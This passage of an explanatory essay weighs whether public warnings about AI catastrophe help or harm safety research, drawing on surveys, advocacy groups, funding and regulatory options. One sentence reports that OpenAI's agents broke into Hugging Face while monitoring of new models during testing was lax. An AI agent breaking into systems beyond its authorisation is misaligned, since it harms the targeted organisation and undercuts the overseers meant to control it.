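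The survey result can be consistent with The Philadelphia Inquirer's report that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, because someone can give a distant catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still reject claims of an imminent one. Some of the people who warned of catastrophe also risked their own money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

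This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but Serazio already accepts that they may be. Whether the warnings help sell AI depends on how customers and investors respond, and he gives no figures for either group. His study of more than 70 AI commercials found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs, which suggests that the companies' advertisers don't expect talk of doom to attract customers. Any commercial benefit would also have to outweigh the political harm to the companies. Curi reports that Anthropic told investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

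The industry's early history is better evidence for the critics' view. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that AI could destroy humanity, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, compared the leading AI companies to oil companies founded by people who were very worried about climate change. Warnings have therefore drawn talent and money into capabilities work even when they weren't intended as marketing.

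People can also distrust AI companies and still believe AI is dangerous. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI surveillance, takes this position in its statement *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, wants Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected. She opposes rules that would entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and study.

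If most people thought like Greer, the companies would get the blame and independent researchers would gain influence. Many Americans may already be close to this view, since they told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards and had little trust in the companies' leaders. Some specialists want similar policies without the talk of extinction. The security experts interviewed in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

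### What silence would cost

Researchers who fear a backlash could stop warning the public. But warnings about AI probably helped create Britain's AI testing institute, just as warnings about nuclear reactors probably helped secure funding for American reactor safety research decades earlier.

Quiet persuasion has worked too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. People trained with this money now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. So a research field can grow without frightening the public, at least while it has generous donors.

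The disadvantage is that other people then lead the public debate. The industry-backed group Leading the Future says it has raised $140 million. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's biggest mistakes, a main complaint was that the field was too insular.

Private warnings can also fail. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer's private request for clearer instructions to operators failed in much the same way.

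Silence could even lead to a worse backlash later. If AI caused a disaster and people learned that safety researchers had expected it and said nothing, they would have good reason to blame the researchers. Official reassurances about British beef damaged public trust in a similar way.

### Measures that could lower the risk

Pairing a warning with a remedy has the best supporting evidence, which comes from health campaigns and the biologists' temporary halt of 1974. For AI, the remedy could include research that should continue. For example, someone who asks for a halt to training stronger models could also ask for more tests of existing ones.

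Messengers from both parties might keep safety research from becoming one party's cause. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, and Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the left, have endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy. In a discussion of *Shift resources to advocacy now*, an essay on AI policy, one participant calls bipartisan advocacy harmless. That claim is too confident, because nobody seems to have tested it. Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money behind the opposing camps has already polarized the field. Still, warnings from company heads did not move the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, so a different messenger might well do better.

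If testing bodies were separate from campaigns, researchers would not have to answer for a campaigner's words. The Center for AI Safety, which does both research and public advocacy, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him soon afterwards, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language. But separation offers limited protection, since METR is mainly a testing body and was still a target of the attacks that Johnston tracked.

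Independent funding would weaken the charge that safety groups work for Anthropic, and it would protect research if AI shares fell. American nuclear safety research shows the danger of relying on the industry. Refusing money from AI companies would only partly satisfy critics, who also object to donors who have invested in those companies. A group with several unrelated donors, including some with no stake in AI, would be more convincing and might also be bolder. Kokotajlo thinks many people in AI safety are too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt the companies.

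Research exemptions have a mixed record. The exemptions in the 2017 American virus rules protected vaccine work but made the review easy to avoid. An AI law could exempt a list of low-risk tests and send riskier experiments to a board that must answer within, say, 30 days. A deadline would reduce the delays that Belrose fears, but no country has tried such a scheme for AI.

An exemption also restrains only the government, so it would not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI fired. The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, but even if he agreed, the promise would cover only OpenAI.
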